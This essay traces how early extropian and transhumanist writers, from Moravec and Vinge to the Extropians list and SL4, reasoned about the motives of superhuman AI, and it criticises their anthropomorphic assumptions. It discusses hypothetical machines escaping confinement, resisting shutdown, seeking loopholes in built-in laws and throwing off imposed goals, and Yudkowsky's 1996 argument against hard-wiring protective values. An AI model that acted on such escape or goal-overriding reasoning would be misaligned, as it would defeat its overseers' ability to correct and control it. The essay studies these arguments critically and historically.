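# Anthropomorphic assumptions about AI motivation in early transhumanist and extropian discussion

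## The Extropians list, its offshoots and what anthropomorphism means

The extropians were a loose group of futurists, most of them American, who from the late 1980s discussed how technology might help people overcome ordinary human limits. Their outlook was a form of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to change their own bodies and minds. They wrote about longer lives, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), nanotechnology, space and artificial intelligence, and many of them were libertarians. On their mailing list, and on others that grew out of it, they argued for years about what a machine more intelligent than any human would want, and whether it would look after people, compete with them, trade with them or ignore them.

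Nobody had such a machine to examine, so posters often argued by analogy. Many compared it to children, slaves, rivals, or people who grow wiser with age. Others objected that this was anthropomorphism, which means inferring that a non-human mind has a human trait only because humans have it.

### The Institute and its lists

The movement began with the magazine *Extropy*. Max More, a British philosophy student who moved to California, and Tom Bell, who used the name T.O. Morrow, published the first issue in 1988. They printed 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000). They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. *Extropy Institute* (More, 1998) defines it as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, vitality, diversity, opportunity, and capacity for growth". A reporter for The Observer (1995) met the group in a crowded Culver City apartment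 and found programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians.

More and Bell also set up the Extropy Institute, a small non-profit that ran conferences, a newsletter and the mailing list. It was probably founded in 1992, the date given in More's 1998 information sheet, Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) and Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. The institute's 2006 closing letter, *Next Steps*, gives 1990, but More's sheet was written much nearer the event.

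The list dates from 1991. More (2001), in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, confirmed that Perry Metzger started it. Metzger soon handed it over. Every message was emailed to every subscriber. Bostrom thought the list was perhaps the most important thing the Institute did, and recalled that many people in the mid-1990s first met transhumanist ideas there. New subscribers received a welcome message, which the list's manager reposted in October 1996 (McFadzean (1996), in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*). It warned them that the list was not "a forum for debating the basics" and that anyone who argued for dying a natural death at sixty could expect to be refuted and then ignored. In May 1998 More (1998), in *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, announced a split. An open list would keep the old name and address and allow debate on anything, including the basics, while Institute members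 would get a separate list.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then one of the youngest regulars, started two offshoots. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) launched a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about smarter-than-human minds as fast as possible, and named the Extropians list as its parent "as much as anything". The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable, and referred people who wanted to discuss these topics back to the Extropians list.

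The other offshoot, SL4 (short for "shock level four"), matters more for the argument about motives. According to a participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Yudkowsky held that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, and split the list off for the most shocking ideas. Its main topics came to include whether artificial intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. SL4 was running by February 2002, when it held its first live chat on a server lent by the Extropy Institute. Yudkowsky (2002) announced the chat in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, where he described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with moderators who preferred advanced topics.

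According to Adrian Tymes, who posted on both lists, the Extropians list later ran into technical trouble and its members rebuilt it on a new platform as extropy-chat. He regards the two as one continuous list (discussion under *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026)). Extropy-chat outlived its sponsor, the Extropy Institute, whose board voted to close the Institute in May 2006, judging its mission "essentially completed" (Extropy Institute's *ANNOUNCE* (2006)).

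### The people

More was president of the Institute and wrote its statement of principles. Robin Hanson, an economist, was at Caltech at the start of the public archive. Hal Finney, a cryptography programmer and later one of the first users of Bitcoin, wrote the summary of extropian philosophy sent with the welcome message. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998 to give the movement a more academic footing. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had a few exchanges with Yudkowsky and other extropians but knew only one of them well, the computer scientist Sasha Chislenko. He wrote about the movement as a sympathetic but worried outsider. Yudkowsky, who left school early and taught himself, became a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which grew out of discussions on the 1999 list.

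Three others appear mainly through their posts: Eugene Leitl, a regular from the first weeks of the public archive; Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who expected superhuman intelligence to arrive early; and Samantha Atkins, a software developer. When another subscriber said the group needed critics, Yudkowsky (2001) named Atkins as "a useful critic" in *Re: ENTROPIAN ALERT!*.

### The vocabulary

The extropians used "Singularity" loosely. *The Extropian Principles*, in the version More (1996) sent to the list, describes it as a time when everything will be so different, and changing so fast, that nobody today can foresee life beyond it. In arguments about AI, the word usually meant the creation of minds smarter than humans and the upheaval expected to follow, a narrower sense that owed much to a 1993 paper by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Posters called a mind far more capable than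 any human a "superintelligence", an "SI" or a "Power".

Yudkowsky proposed building a seed AI. As Goertzel explained the idea in 2000, programmers would first write a fairly simple program with moderate intelligence and the ability to modify its own code. The program would use its intelligence to improve that code, and each improved version would be better at making further improvements. Such a machine would have no childhood and no ancestors. It could also, in principle, rewrite its goals, so its eventual goals would depend on whether it had any reason to keep the original ones.

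A supergoal is a goal that an agent values for itself, and a subgoal is one that it values only because it serves another goal. Suppose a program has the single supergoal of finding a cure for malaria. It will try to get computer time and keep running, but only because both help it find the cure. If it concluded that shutting down and freeing its hardware for a better program would bring the cure sooner, it would shut down, because it has no separate wish to live.

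Humans, by contrast, commonly fear death and want status because these motives helped our ancestors leave descendants, but people feel them as wants in their own right and keep them even when they will have no descendants. So a poster who wrote that a machine would want to survive could have meant that survival would be one of its supergoals, as it more or less is for us, or that survival would be useful to it for some other purpose. The two readings need different evidence and predict different behaviour in the malaria case.

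### Four inferences under one name

Calling an inference anthropomorphic criticizes the reasoning behind it, but the conclusion may still be true. For example, human greed is a bad reason to expect a machine to gather resources, but the forecast might be better supported by the fact that nearly any large project uses resources. Critics can also overreach by concluding that a machine will not have a trait because it need not have it. The debates also applied the word "anthropomorphic" to several kinds of reasoning, and a flaw in one does not imply a flaw in the others.

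The simplest kind of anthropomorphism projects a human feeling onto a machine. One example is the argument that because people resent being made to work without pay, a machine made to do so will resent its owners and may one day turn on them. This argument silently assumes that whatever notices unfair treatment also has an emotion about it. In humans the two occur together, but a machine might keep an exact record of how its owners treated it and have no inclination to act on it.

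Projecting a relationship is subtler, because it brings in a whole story at once. The reading list in the welcome message included *Mind Children*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The title presents intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. That analogy easily leads people to expect that the machines will look after us in our old age, but children also rebel, move away and inherit. The analogy fits nearly any forecast, and it doesn't indicate which part of family life a machine would reproduce.

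Another assumption is moral growth, the expectation that a smarter mind will be kinder. The extropians held a version of this about themselves. More forecasts in his principles that longer lives will foster wisdom and restrain recklessness, and Goertzel quotes More's promise that the extropian version of Nietzsche's superior human "will exude benevolence, emanating its excess of health and self-confidence". More may be right, but he was writing about improved humans, who start with human sympathies that age and confidence might enlarge. Applying the forecast to a seed AI requires some reason to think that intelligence by itself produces sympathy. Examples of wise old people don't provide that reason, since all of them had sympathy to begin with.

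Forecasts based on evolution or economics may not be anthropomorphic. If many machines copy themselves with small differences between the copies, those that put more effort into copying will leave more copies. In time most machines will be of that sort, whatever the first designers wanted. Similarly, if a machine needs something people have, and buying it costs less than seizing it, the machine will trade. Neither argument assumes that machines think like humans, and the first also applies to viruses.

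This style came naturally on a list whose recommended books included Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, and whose principles praised game theory for showing the benefits of cooperation. It can still go wrong. Selection needs a population, inherited differences and time, and a single machine that designs its own successor may not provide them. Trade needs parties who cannot easily rob one another. Merchants under a legal system generally meet that condition, but a superintelligence dealing with everybody else may not. A writer who assumes these conditions hold because they usually do in human life is still reasoning from the human case, though in more scientific terms.

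The extropians' hope of becoming superhuman themselves complicates all of this. They hoped to do so partly through uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its mind on a computer. An upload would start with all of a person's motives, so reasoning from humans to uploads is reasonable, at least until the upload starts to edit itself. The word "posthuman" could cover such a person, and posters did not always make clear whether they meant a mind that had started as a human or one built from scratch.

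### What survives of the discussion

Almost everything a reader can check today dates from after July 1996. The list was private until then. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that subscribers needed an author's permission to forward a post. Harvey Newstrom, quoted by Yudkowsky (1999) in *Re: Nextropians*, remembered the list as open only to paying members. More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*, agreed that one purpose of the privacy was to let people speak without their views getting back to an employer. On 25 July 1996, More told subscribers that the list had moved to a new server and that posts were now appearing in an archive that anyone could read on the web.

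Leitl asked a week later where the older posts were. More (1996) replied in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* that there was no archive for the first five years, but this was true only of a public archive. Within days, Hanson (1996) mentioned in *Old Extropians Archives* that he had "many megs" of private copies. He suggested that one volunteer collect everyone's copies, along with permissions to publish, and run a program to remove posts by anyone who had not agreed. Three years later, Yudkowsky heard that the early posts were gone and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), who had practically all of them, answered "Eliezer, relax!" in *Re: Nextropians*. No complete public collection followed. Some pieces did circulate, including a sheet of statistics that Wilson (1994) forwarded to another list in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*. It recorded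 24 messages from 21 people between 23 May and 3 June 1994, but Wilson forwarded it because the Extropians list had gone quiet, so these figures don't represent normal traffic.

The public years are far better documented. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* has about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, and adding extropy-chat brings the total to 256,000 over twenty years. The first total looks sound, since a notice from late November 2002, Extropy Institute's *#Extropy Chat Reminder* (2002), is number 116,863 in a surviving copy of the archive. SL4 was much smaller. A December 2009 message forwarding Salamon (2009), *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, is number 20,815 there.

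Individual dates need more care. The *Extropians* index page for August 2000 lists 1,633 messages with time stamps from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' computer clocks were wrong. One widely used copy of the old list also stops about a year and a half before extropy-chat begins, leaving a gap in the record.

Later readers distort the record more, because they tend to quote the members who became well known, such as Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom and Finney. The Wikipedia passage that introduces the interactive version lists only eleven notable members out of those 2,000 authors, and the published totals do not show how much of the traffic these few wrote. An idea that appears under a famous name in 1998 may have been common by then, or may have come from a subscriber nobody now remembers. Because the first five years of the archive are closed, it is often impossible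 to find out who had the idea first. The evidence for those years is mostly in the magazine and the books on the subscribers' reading list.

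## 1986 to 1995: machines imagined as heirs, workers and rivals

Subscribers to the Extropians list had read a lot about thinking machines before they began to argue about them. Many knew Moravec's *Mind Children*, Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity and decades of science fiction about robots. These writers disagreed about whether machines would serve people, succeed them or fight them. Most combined comparisons to human life with arguments that would apply to any mind, often within a few lines.

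### Perfect servants

The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) the robots revolt against their makers (Harris 2022, *The History of AI Rights Research*). Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three built-in laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that would break either of the first two. Harris searched 270 academic works on the moral standing of artificial beings and found Asimov's name in 71 and *Frankenstein* in 30.

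Asimov's laws draw little on human psychology, since they rank a robot's own survival last. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) shows how a design of that kind could go wrong. Its machines have a single directive, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They follow it so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomize anyone who resists. Unlike Čapek's robots, which rebel as human slaves have done, they ruin people's lives without resentment or ambition.

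In a 1960 paper that Harris quotes, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, set aside the cruelty of slavery and asked whether it could work. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient. He thought these aims conflict because a more intelligent slave will be less willing to do things the owner's way instead of his own. Human slaves have their own way of doing things because they have wants that no owner gave them, and intelligence helps them pursue those wants. Wiener's rule applies to a machine only if the machine also acquires wants of its own.

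In 1974 the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi tried to resolve Wiener's paradox but ended in a dilemma. To give a robot all of our goals and no others, engineers would need almost unlimited knowledge of what people want, now and in every situation that might arise. A robot would need the same knowledge to obey Asimov's first law, because it would have to know what will help or harm people in the long run. Versenyi concluded that the only safe robot would be one built just like a human being, from the same organic materials and with the same psychology. It would understand harm as well as we do, but it would lose much of its usefulness.

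The point about knowledge is a good independent argument, because it holds whatever the robot is made of. The remedy is weaker, because a copy of a human being would presumably dislike servitude as much as the rest of us, which brings back Wiener's paradox, and would follow moral rules only about as well as people do. A machine might also learn what harms people without being human, as vets learn what harms other species, though it would still need some reason to act on that knowledge.

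### Mind children

Moravec, who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, also wrote of robots as slaves, but his best-known image for them is the child. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described and looked forward to a "postbiological" future in which our "artificial progeny" have displaced the human race.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) briefly set out his argument for describing intelligent machines as family. People pass on genes, but also culture, through example, language, books and lately machines. Measured as information, culture is already by far the larger inheritance. Once robots were fully intelligent, culture could carry on without biology. Moravec expected such machines to grow up among us, "learning our skills, sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values".

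Machines could learn human values through cultural inheritance without adopting them. A historian can describe the values of ancient Sparta in detail and still reject them. Children largely adopt the values of the people who raise them, but they are born with a need for affection and approval, and a robot's designers would have to supply any equivalent.

Moravec's article *After Life* (1989), adapted from his book, described a robot that learns by conditioning. Its programs send a success message when, say, its batteries are full, and a trouble message when it is about to hit something. Other software records the circumstances that came before each message and sends a weaker message of the same kind when similar circumstances return, so the robot gradually learns to avoid the steps that lead to trouble. If the messages don't weaken enough along the chain, the robot may develop a phobia or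 an addiction. An owner could train it by saying "good" or "bad". Later models would also simulate the minds of people nearby, and a module that sent a trouble message whenever the simulation showed distress would condition the robot to act kindly. Moravec added that people might have to scold such a robot for ascribing "robotomorphic" feelings to humans.

This is an engineering approach that doesn't rely on a comparison to family. It makes a robot's kindness depend on one module that somebody has to decide to install, and a robot without it could be just as clever. Even with the module, the robot might not behave as its designers want. The module responds to distress in the robot's model of a person, so a robot could satisfy it by keeping people sedated, much as Williamson's machines might have done.

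Moravec was less consistent about whether robots would stay obedient. In 1991 he predicted that robot slaves would make more and more of their own decisions "and so will slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own". This conflates deciding how to do a job with deciding which jobs are worth doing. The malaria program from the previous section might make millions of decisions, all for the sake of its one supergoal. Moravec (1994) took nearly the opposite view in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. Enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance, he wrote, because the owner has to overcome the slave's inherited needs, "but a robot can be constructed to enjoy the role". He cited as precedents the worker castes of social insects and the self-sacrificing mothers of all species.

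He applied the idea to fully automated companies. Powerful reasoning modules would make a company's plans, while much simpler modules, or a set of axioms, would determine which outcomes it found desirable. Voters could require these simpler modules or axioms to include an enlarged version of Asimov's laws, perhaps the entire body of corporate law. Such companies would have no desire to cheat and would be "happy to die to ensure their legality", though they might sometimes interpret the laws creatively, and conveying the intended meaning would take a period of tuning. The design separates intelligence from goals, so improving a company's planning would not change its goals.

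In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired, Platt asked Moravec whether the companies would hunt for loopholes as present-day businesses do. Moravec said that while robots remained under human control their goals "will be imitations of ours", but he allowed that a malfunction might produce a rogue company, and he proposed police clauses that would make the law-abiding companies suppress it. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with breaches of the first. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and he called crafting these machines and their laws the most important thing humanity would ever do. Few parents talk about their children this way, so Moravec evidently put little weight on the family comparison when he thought about control.

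The comparison had more influence on his attitude to being replaced. In an extract from the same interview kept by Elon University, he insists that the robots will no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. This is a judgement about what counts as a loss, and someone could accept it and still expect the machines to care nothing for the people alive when they take over.

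Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used Moravec's image in much the same spirit in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994). He expected people to replace their organs and eventually their brains with better artificial parts, becoming machines themselves. He therefore saw little sense in talk of "us" and "them" and preferred Moravec's term "mind-children". Robots would inherit the earth, he concluded, "but they will be our children". The word is as reasonable for people who rebuild themselves piece by piece as it is for uploads. But Minsky also used it for minds that engineers would design, and he left open what they would be like. He wrote that new brains need not start out as ours do, and asked what these children should know, how many we should make "and who should decide their attributes". Calling such minds children cannot tell us what their attributes will be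 if somebody has to decide them. The phrase has lasted, and Spinney (2026) used it in the title of a Guardian article.

### Machines under selection

In 1989 Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who later headed a "Brain Builder Group" in Japan, used the word "artilect", short for artificial intellect, for a machine that might become vastly more intelligent than people. He argued that nobody could count on such a machine to stay friendly.

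De Garis argued that an artilect would improve itself by trying out changes to its own structure and keeping those that worked, so it would need a standard for judging them. A higher level of the design can supply the standard for most changes, but no level is above the top one, so an artilect that changed its top level would have no standard left. In biology the standard is survival, and de Garis thought an artilect might have no alternative to it. People would be too limited to understand the changes, so they could not foresee the results. Any sympathy for humans that the designers had put in might vanish in a later experiment, and an artilect short of materials could then decide to get rid of whichever inferior species consumed the most. For the same reason, he thought Asimov's laws would be useless in a machine that alters itself at random.

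De Garis's argument does not assume that an artilect feels as people do, but it is weak where it assumes that an artilect would experiment on its own highest goals. The malaria program could use its current supergoal to judge any change to that goal. It would reject a change that stopped it from aiming to cure malaria, because the changed program would be unlikely to find the cure. Accidents might still alter the goal, and a population of competing machines would still be subject to selection, but neither follows from self-modification alone. Part of de Garis's conclusion was also true by definition, since he granted that engineers would build fairly intelligent machines that remained totally obedient but declined to call them artilects.

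Elsewhere de Garis did reason from human behaviour. He observed that we kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms, so an artilect might treat us the same way. He also wondered whether an experimental artilect would let its "parents" terminate it if they judged it a failure. This is a problem only if the artilect has some reason to go on existing, and he had not yet given it one. He expected humanity to split over artilects into "Cosmists", who would let them evolve freely, and "Terras", who would try to stop them, and he thought the conflict might become a war.

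Moravec's picture of the far future was closer to this than his talk of children suggests. People who wanted to turn themselves into machines of unlimited power would have to leave Earth, and some companies would go bankrupt and leave automated divisions behind in space. Moravec called both the emigrants and the abandoned divisions "Exes". They would redesign themselves continually, and the laws built into the former companies would matter less and less. But each Ex might keep a "constitution", a set of general principles it deliberately left unquestioned while changing everything else. This would supply the fixed standard that de Garis thought would be missing. Even constitutions would change occasionally, by accident or after much study, and the more effective ones would spread.

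Moravec still expected Exes to behave decently for the most part. He asked of the former humans, "Why choose to become a psychopath?" The question is reasonable for someone who begins with ordinary human sympathies, but it doesn't apply to an Ex that began as a mining company. His argument from reputation is better because it doesn't depend on human feelings. A person can keep up relationships with about two hundred others, whereas an Ex could remember its dealings with billions, so cheats would have trouble finding partners and trustworthy Exes would prosper. But reputation would protect only those who have something to trade. Moravec thought that an entity that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, and that this might be the routine fate of humans who stayed too long on Earth before leaving.

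### Confinement, rules and the treatment of animals

Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology widely known, gave human drives a smaller role in his account of AI. He separated technical AI, which deals with the physical world and leads to automated engineering, from social AI, which deals with human minds and leads to machines that can pass for people in conversation. Under this division, a machine could design better engines without wanting anything that a human engineer wants. Such a machine could still be dangerous. According to Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Drexler agreed that superhuman machines would be a threat, and hoped to confine them with rules or physical barriers so that people could safely examine and use their results.

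Vinge thought neither would work. He argued against physical barriers by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. The example makes a persuasive case that a machine could escape, but the wish to escape comes from the human prisoner in it, and Vinge offered no separate reason why a machine would have that wish.

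Vinge's case against Asimov-style rules depends on human motives rather than machine ones. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than one without them, and that people competing for money, military advantage or even artistic success would favour the more capable machine. Assuming human psychology is appropriate here because humans would be making the choice. Vinge did not say that an obedient superhuman mind was impossible. He called the Asimov dream "a wonderful one" and pictured a willing slave that could satisfy its owner's every safe wish with 99.9% of its time left over.

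He used "the different ways we relate to animals" to judge how badly things might otherwise go. An ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He considered human extinction possible, but perhaps not the worst outcome. Superhuman minds might keep minds of about human level as components. Some of these might do nothing but signal processing, while others might be so single-minded that today they would belong in a mental hospital.

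The comparison with animals illustrates that the stronger party gets to choose, but it is poor evidence about what a machine would choose. People eat pigs, pamper dogs and protect whales because of particular human appetites and affections, and a machine may have none of them. Vinge also mentioned a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered from the statistician I. J. Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He liked it but reported that most of his friends did not believe it and that the benefit of following it was hard to state. Inferiors can do little in return, so a mind would benefit from the rule only if some still greater mind existed and followed it too.

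Vinge came closest to questioning human motives as a model for AI when he discussed intelligence amplification, his term for making people smarter with computers and networks. He had hoped that this route would be clearly safer than AI, until one of his informal reviewers pointed out that it could create a sinister elite. Vinge conceded that evolution has left humans inclined to treat competition as a matter of life and death, even where it no longer needs to be. He wrote that a creature built from scratch "might possibly" be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". On this view, the aggression people fear in machines comes from human evolution, and a designed mind could lack it. Such a mind could also lack affection, which has the same origin. In 1998 Vinge and the list members discussed whether anyone could predict such a mind's motives at all.

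## 1996 to 1997: would a smarter machine be a more moral one?

In September 1996, subscribers to the Extropians list were arguing over what superhuman minds would do with the solar system. In December they took up the underlying question of whether a mind gets better values just by getting smarter. Yudkowsky was sure it does. He fiercely criticized anyone who expected machines to have human instincts, yet his own argument against controlling machines drew on how people behave when others restrain them.

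### Would machines consume everything?

Leitl doubted that minds beyond the human level would leave people enough to live on. He suspected that events would be "Darwinian", with the most accessible resources, such as the asteroid belt, the comets and the airless moons, running out first. In *Darwinian Extropy*, Robbins (1996) replied that he assumed people would design such minds to behave kindly at first, rather than expecting them to be kind by chance. He had mistaken Leitl's words for Max More's, and corrected this in a second post the next day. There he added that dismantling the Earth might distract an AI civilization from its purpose as easily as serve it. He thought that the urge to consume and grow usually belongs to "the lower mind (or no mind at all)", and that a higher intellect can control it.

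The first reply is right that designers choose where a machine starts. The remark about lower minds is based on people, who have both appetites and intellectual interests and sometimes have to choose between them. A machine with no appetites might still want a great deal of matter for its intellectual work. Clemmensen described such a machine in the same thread. It would try to maximize its computing speed and capacity until some breakthrough gave it a different goal, and meanwhile it would use up everything in its star system. It would leave other stars alone, because any mass it sent to them could add to its computing power much sooner at home.

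Clemmensen then suggested that each star system might have one superintelligence, and that all of them might have reached the same "super-logical conclusion" that star travel is uneconomical. Hanson answered that what is economical depends on the preferences of whoever is deciding. Two days later he asked what process could lead so many minds to give almost no weight to distant returns. Clemmensen replied that a superintelligence might turn itself into a neutron star and think so fast that any profit from another star would lie impossibly far in its future. Hanson objected that he didn't see why a mind's hardware should determine its discount rate, meaning how much less it values a benefit for having to wait.

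He was right. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, ten years might feel like ten million, but that does not determine how much it would object to waiting. The objection also applies well beyond star travel. A mind can use logic to work out which means suit its preferences, but anyone who expects all superintelligences to share a preference has to explain where it would come from.

### Children, and the instinct to survive

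In November David Musick asked the list how people could avoid being destroyed by machines that had outgrown them. Lorrey (1996), in *Re: Transforming Ourselves*, called this "an easy one" and advised, "Raise them as our children." The rest of his reply was that people should teach the machines that they continue our species and our families, since including them was "the only stable solution". Lorrey assumed that machines would respond to upbringing as children do, which was already the weak point in Moravec's talk of cultural inheritance. He also did not address Musick's worry that the machines would be stronger than people, whereas human parents do most of their raising while they are bigger and better informed than the child. His claim about stability may be stronger, because an outsider has less reason than a member to protect a group, but membership would still have to offer the machine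 something it wanted.

A post from the same thread, *Transforming Ourselves* (1996), imagined future beings who would want to harness the sun, or even turn it off to avoid wasting its energy. The author reminded readers that "these guys are hard-core Extropians" and called the pursuit of extropy "just the most intelligent, self-serving approach". It is easier to spot greed or jealousy in someone else's picture of a superior mind than to notice that the mind one imagines shares one's own philosophy.

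Other subscribers traced every goal to survival. Vucinic (1996), in *Re: U-Prime (and the Universe as 'God')*, held that all human goals, including science, are subgoals of the urges to stay alive and reproduce. De Vries, in *Re: Survival ethic (U-Prime)*, agreed: "The only reason we explore is to survive." Both confused why a motive evolved with what the person who has it wants. Curiosity may have spread because curious ancestors lived longer, but explorers also go to places likely to kill them. Vucinic suggested one odd consequence of the theory, that a species that had removed every threat to its survival might have no goals left and destroy itself.

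Yudkowsky answered de Vries on 22 November. He separated ethics, which a mind can work out by reasoning, from "morality", his word for our evolved social instincts, among which he counted self-righteousness and racism. Teenagers rebel and the Establishment resists, he wrote, because both re-enact fights between a young challenger and the tribe's old chief. He thought only a moron would program such instincts into a Power, and that any Power that found them in itself would erase them. He took the same view of the survival instinct. He argued that the Powers would have no competitors and would not fight one another, because they would all share a "common, obvious, and observer-symmetrical ethical system". He told the other side to "quit welding your personal morality and paranoia onto the Powers". Ten days later he applied this argument to the fear that superior minds would dismiss us as insignificant.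 He traced that fear to an evolved dread of being replaced, and saw "no reason why our paranoia should be binding on the Powers".

This works well as criticism of de Vries, but Yudkowsky overlooked survival as a subgoal, which gives even the malaria program a reason to keep running. His prediction that a Power would erase its instincts is also incomplete. People who see through their own jealousy may want to be rid of it because it spoils other things they care about. A Power would likewise need to care about something else before it could find an instinct absurd, and Yudkowsky needed to say what that would be.

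### "The greatest known danger to humanity"

The thread "Trans- vs. Non-human" began as a dispute about people. Leitl had said that "better" depends on the observer, and a subscriber posting as QueeneMUSE (1996), in *Re: Trans- vs. Non-human*, replied that some human qualities are objectively better and that transhumans should keep them. Damien Sullivan, a subscriber at Caltech who signed himself "Twirlip of Greymist", disagreed, pointing out that "better" means higher on some scale of value, so anyone who uses the word has to say which scale.

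Somebody then raised the same question about machines. Yudkowsky quoted the message on 8 December without its author's name. It argued that superintelligence need not bring equally sophisticated values, as human experience shows, and it proposed a path that "leaves certain values inerasably etched on the newborn power". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Among humans, greater intelligence does not reliably bring better values.
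2. A superintelligence could therefore be far more capable than people without having better values than they do.
3. Once a superintelligence with bad values was running, people would be unable to correct it.
4. Its makers could give it certain values at the start, in a form that it could not erase.
5. They should therefore do so.

The message did not say that people would be unable to correct the machine later, but without that assumption there would be little reason to make its values permanent. The appeal to human experience is legitimate here, because one clever and cruel person refutes the claim that intelligence always brings goodness. Human experience does not rule out a change somewhere above the human range, however, and Yudkowsky hinted at a "possible flaw" in the sentence without explaining it. Sullivan (1996) pursued this the next day. He granted that humans have a wider range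 of values than animals do, so minds beyond ours might have still more complex values. But he had seen no evidence that human geniuses have more complex values than other people, and in any case "having complex values doesn't imply being ethical". The claim that intelligence and goals can vary separately is now called the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's 2012 name for it. The proposal to make values permanent is more doubtful, because it needs engineers who can do this and who know which values to choose.

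Yudkowsky replied in capitals that this line of thought was "the greatest known danger to humanity". Nuclear war was not worth mentioning beside it, and even runaway nanomachines might leave survivors. His argument, with one step filled in from a post he wrote three weeks later, goes like this:

1. A Power is ethical to the extent that it can override its emotions.
2. A permanent goal of protecting humans would work like an emotion that the Power could not override.
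3. It would therefore interfere with the ethical system that the Power would otherwise adopt, and leave the Power less mature and less stable.
4. However well people designed the leash, the Power would at some point start trying to get round it.
5. That struggle would take place inside the Power's own mind, so the Power would almost certainly win.
6. It would come out of the struggle with "the emotional maturity of a flatworm", along with whatever emotions it had stirred up to defeat its protectiveness, and might squash humanity like bugs.
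7. People should therefore not try to impose the goal.

He also warned about what could happen if the constraint held. A Power with one goal fixed above all others might become a well-meaning dictatorship that nobody could challenge, and he cited "With Folded Hands". This is the best part of the post because it relies only on the danger of pursuing a badly chosen goal with great ability, and not on the machine having any human traits.

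The main argument assumes that a Power would react to suppression as humans do. People who suppress a strong feeling sometimes stay childish in that respect, and the feeling may break out later with added anger, because the suppression frustrates their other feelings. Yudkowsky's Power has no such history. Its highest goal would restrain it only if it already wanted something else, and the argument doesn't explain why it would want to escape that goal. The objection to de Garis applies here too, since a Power that valued protecting humans above all would use that goal to judge any plan to drop it.

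In November Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of programming a Power with the young challenger's urge to overthrow the chief. He had removed instincts from his picture of the machine one at a time, but in December he still described a Power that grew up under a restraint, came to resent it like a thwarted adolescent, and overthrew the people who had imposed it.

Yudkowsky's later view of emotion also undermines the comparison between a fixed goal and a suppressed feeling. In February 1999 he praised Bostrom for imagining AIs that were "non-anthropomorphized", though still not alien enough for his taste, and explained that human emotions are much more than a set of goals. Anger, he said, adds a wish to hit somebody, but it also changes our opinion of that person and brings its own intuitions and reflexes, because emotions once made up an entire ancestral mind. If so, a programmer who gives a machine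 the goal of protecting humans has not given it an emotion, and the machine lacks the other parts of emotion that make a frustrated human dangerous.

### Hard wiring and resentment

The quarrel resumed at the end of the month, when the programmer Lee Daniel Crocker said that he would hard-wire any robot not to kill him and leave the wires in place until solid reasoning convinced him to cut them. Yudkowsky replied on 29 December that this would destabilize the robot's goal system and then either fail or, if it worked, end in disaster. He said that evolution had attempted the same thing with human emotions, which raise or lower the value a goal seems to have, but that people can override them even when this is ruinous for their genes, as celibacy is. He asked how Crocker would manage to fix a robot's goals in place if evolution could not fix ours without turning us into morons.

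He also argued that in any capable mind, many ordinary chains of thought would lead to questioning the goal of protecting humans. Programmers who tried to block all of them would probably cripple the system. If they blocked fewer, the protected goals would become "islands" in "a sea of resentment", and the resentment would end up directing most of what the machine did. A program that watched for forbidden thoughts would run into the halting problem, since Alan Turing had proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

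The celibacy example shows less than Yudkowsky wanted. A monk overrides one desire with the help of other human motives, such as devotion or the wish for a monastery's respect. A mind with a single supergoal has nothing comparable to set against it. Turing's result doesn't rule out a watching program, since a cautious one could block every thought it failed to clear. That would make the machine slower and duller, which was Yudkowsky's other complaint, so the worry about crippling a mind stands, and engineers could test it. But nothing in the design he describes would produce the resentment he added.

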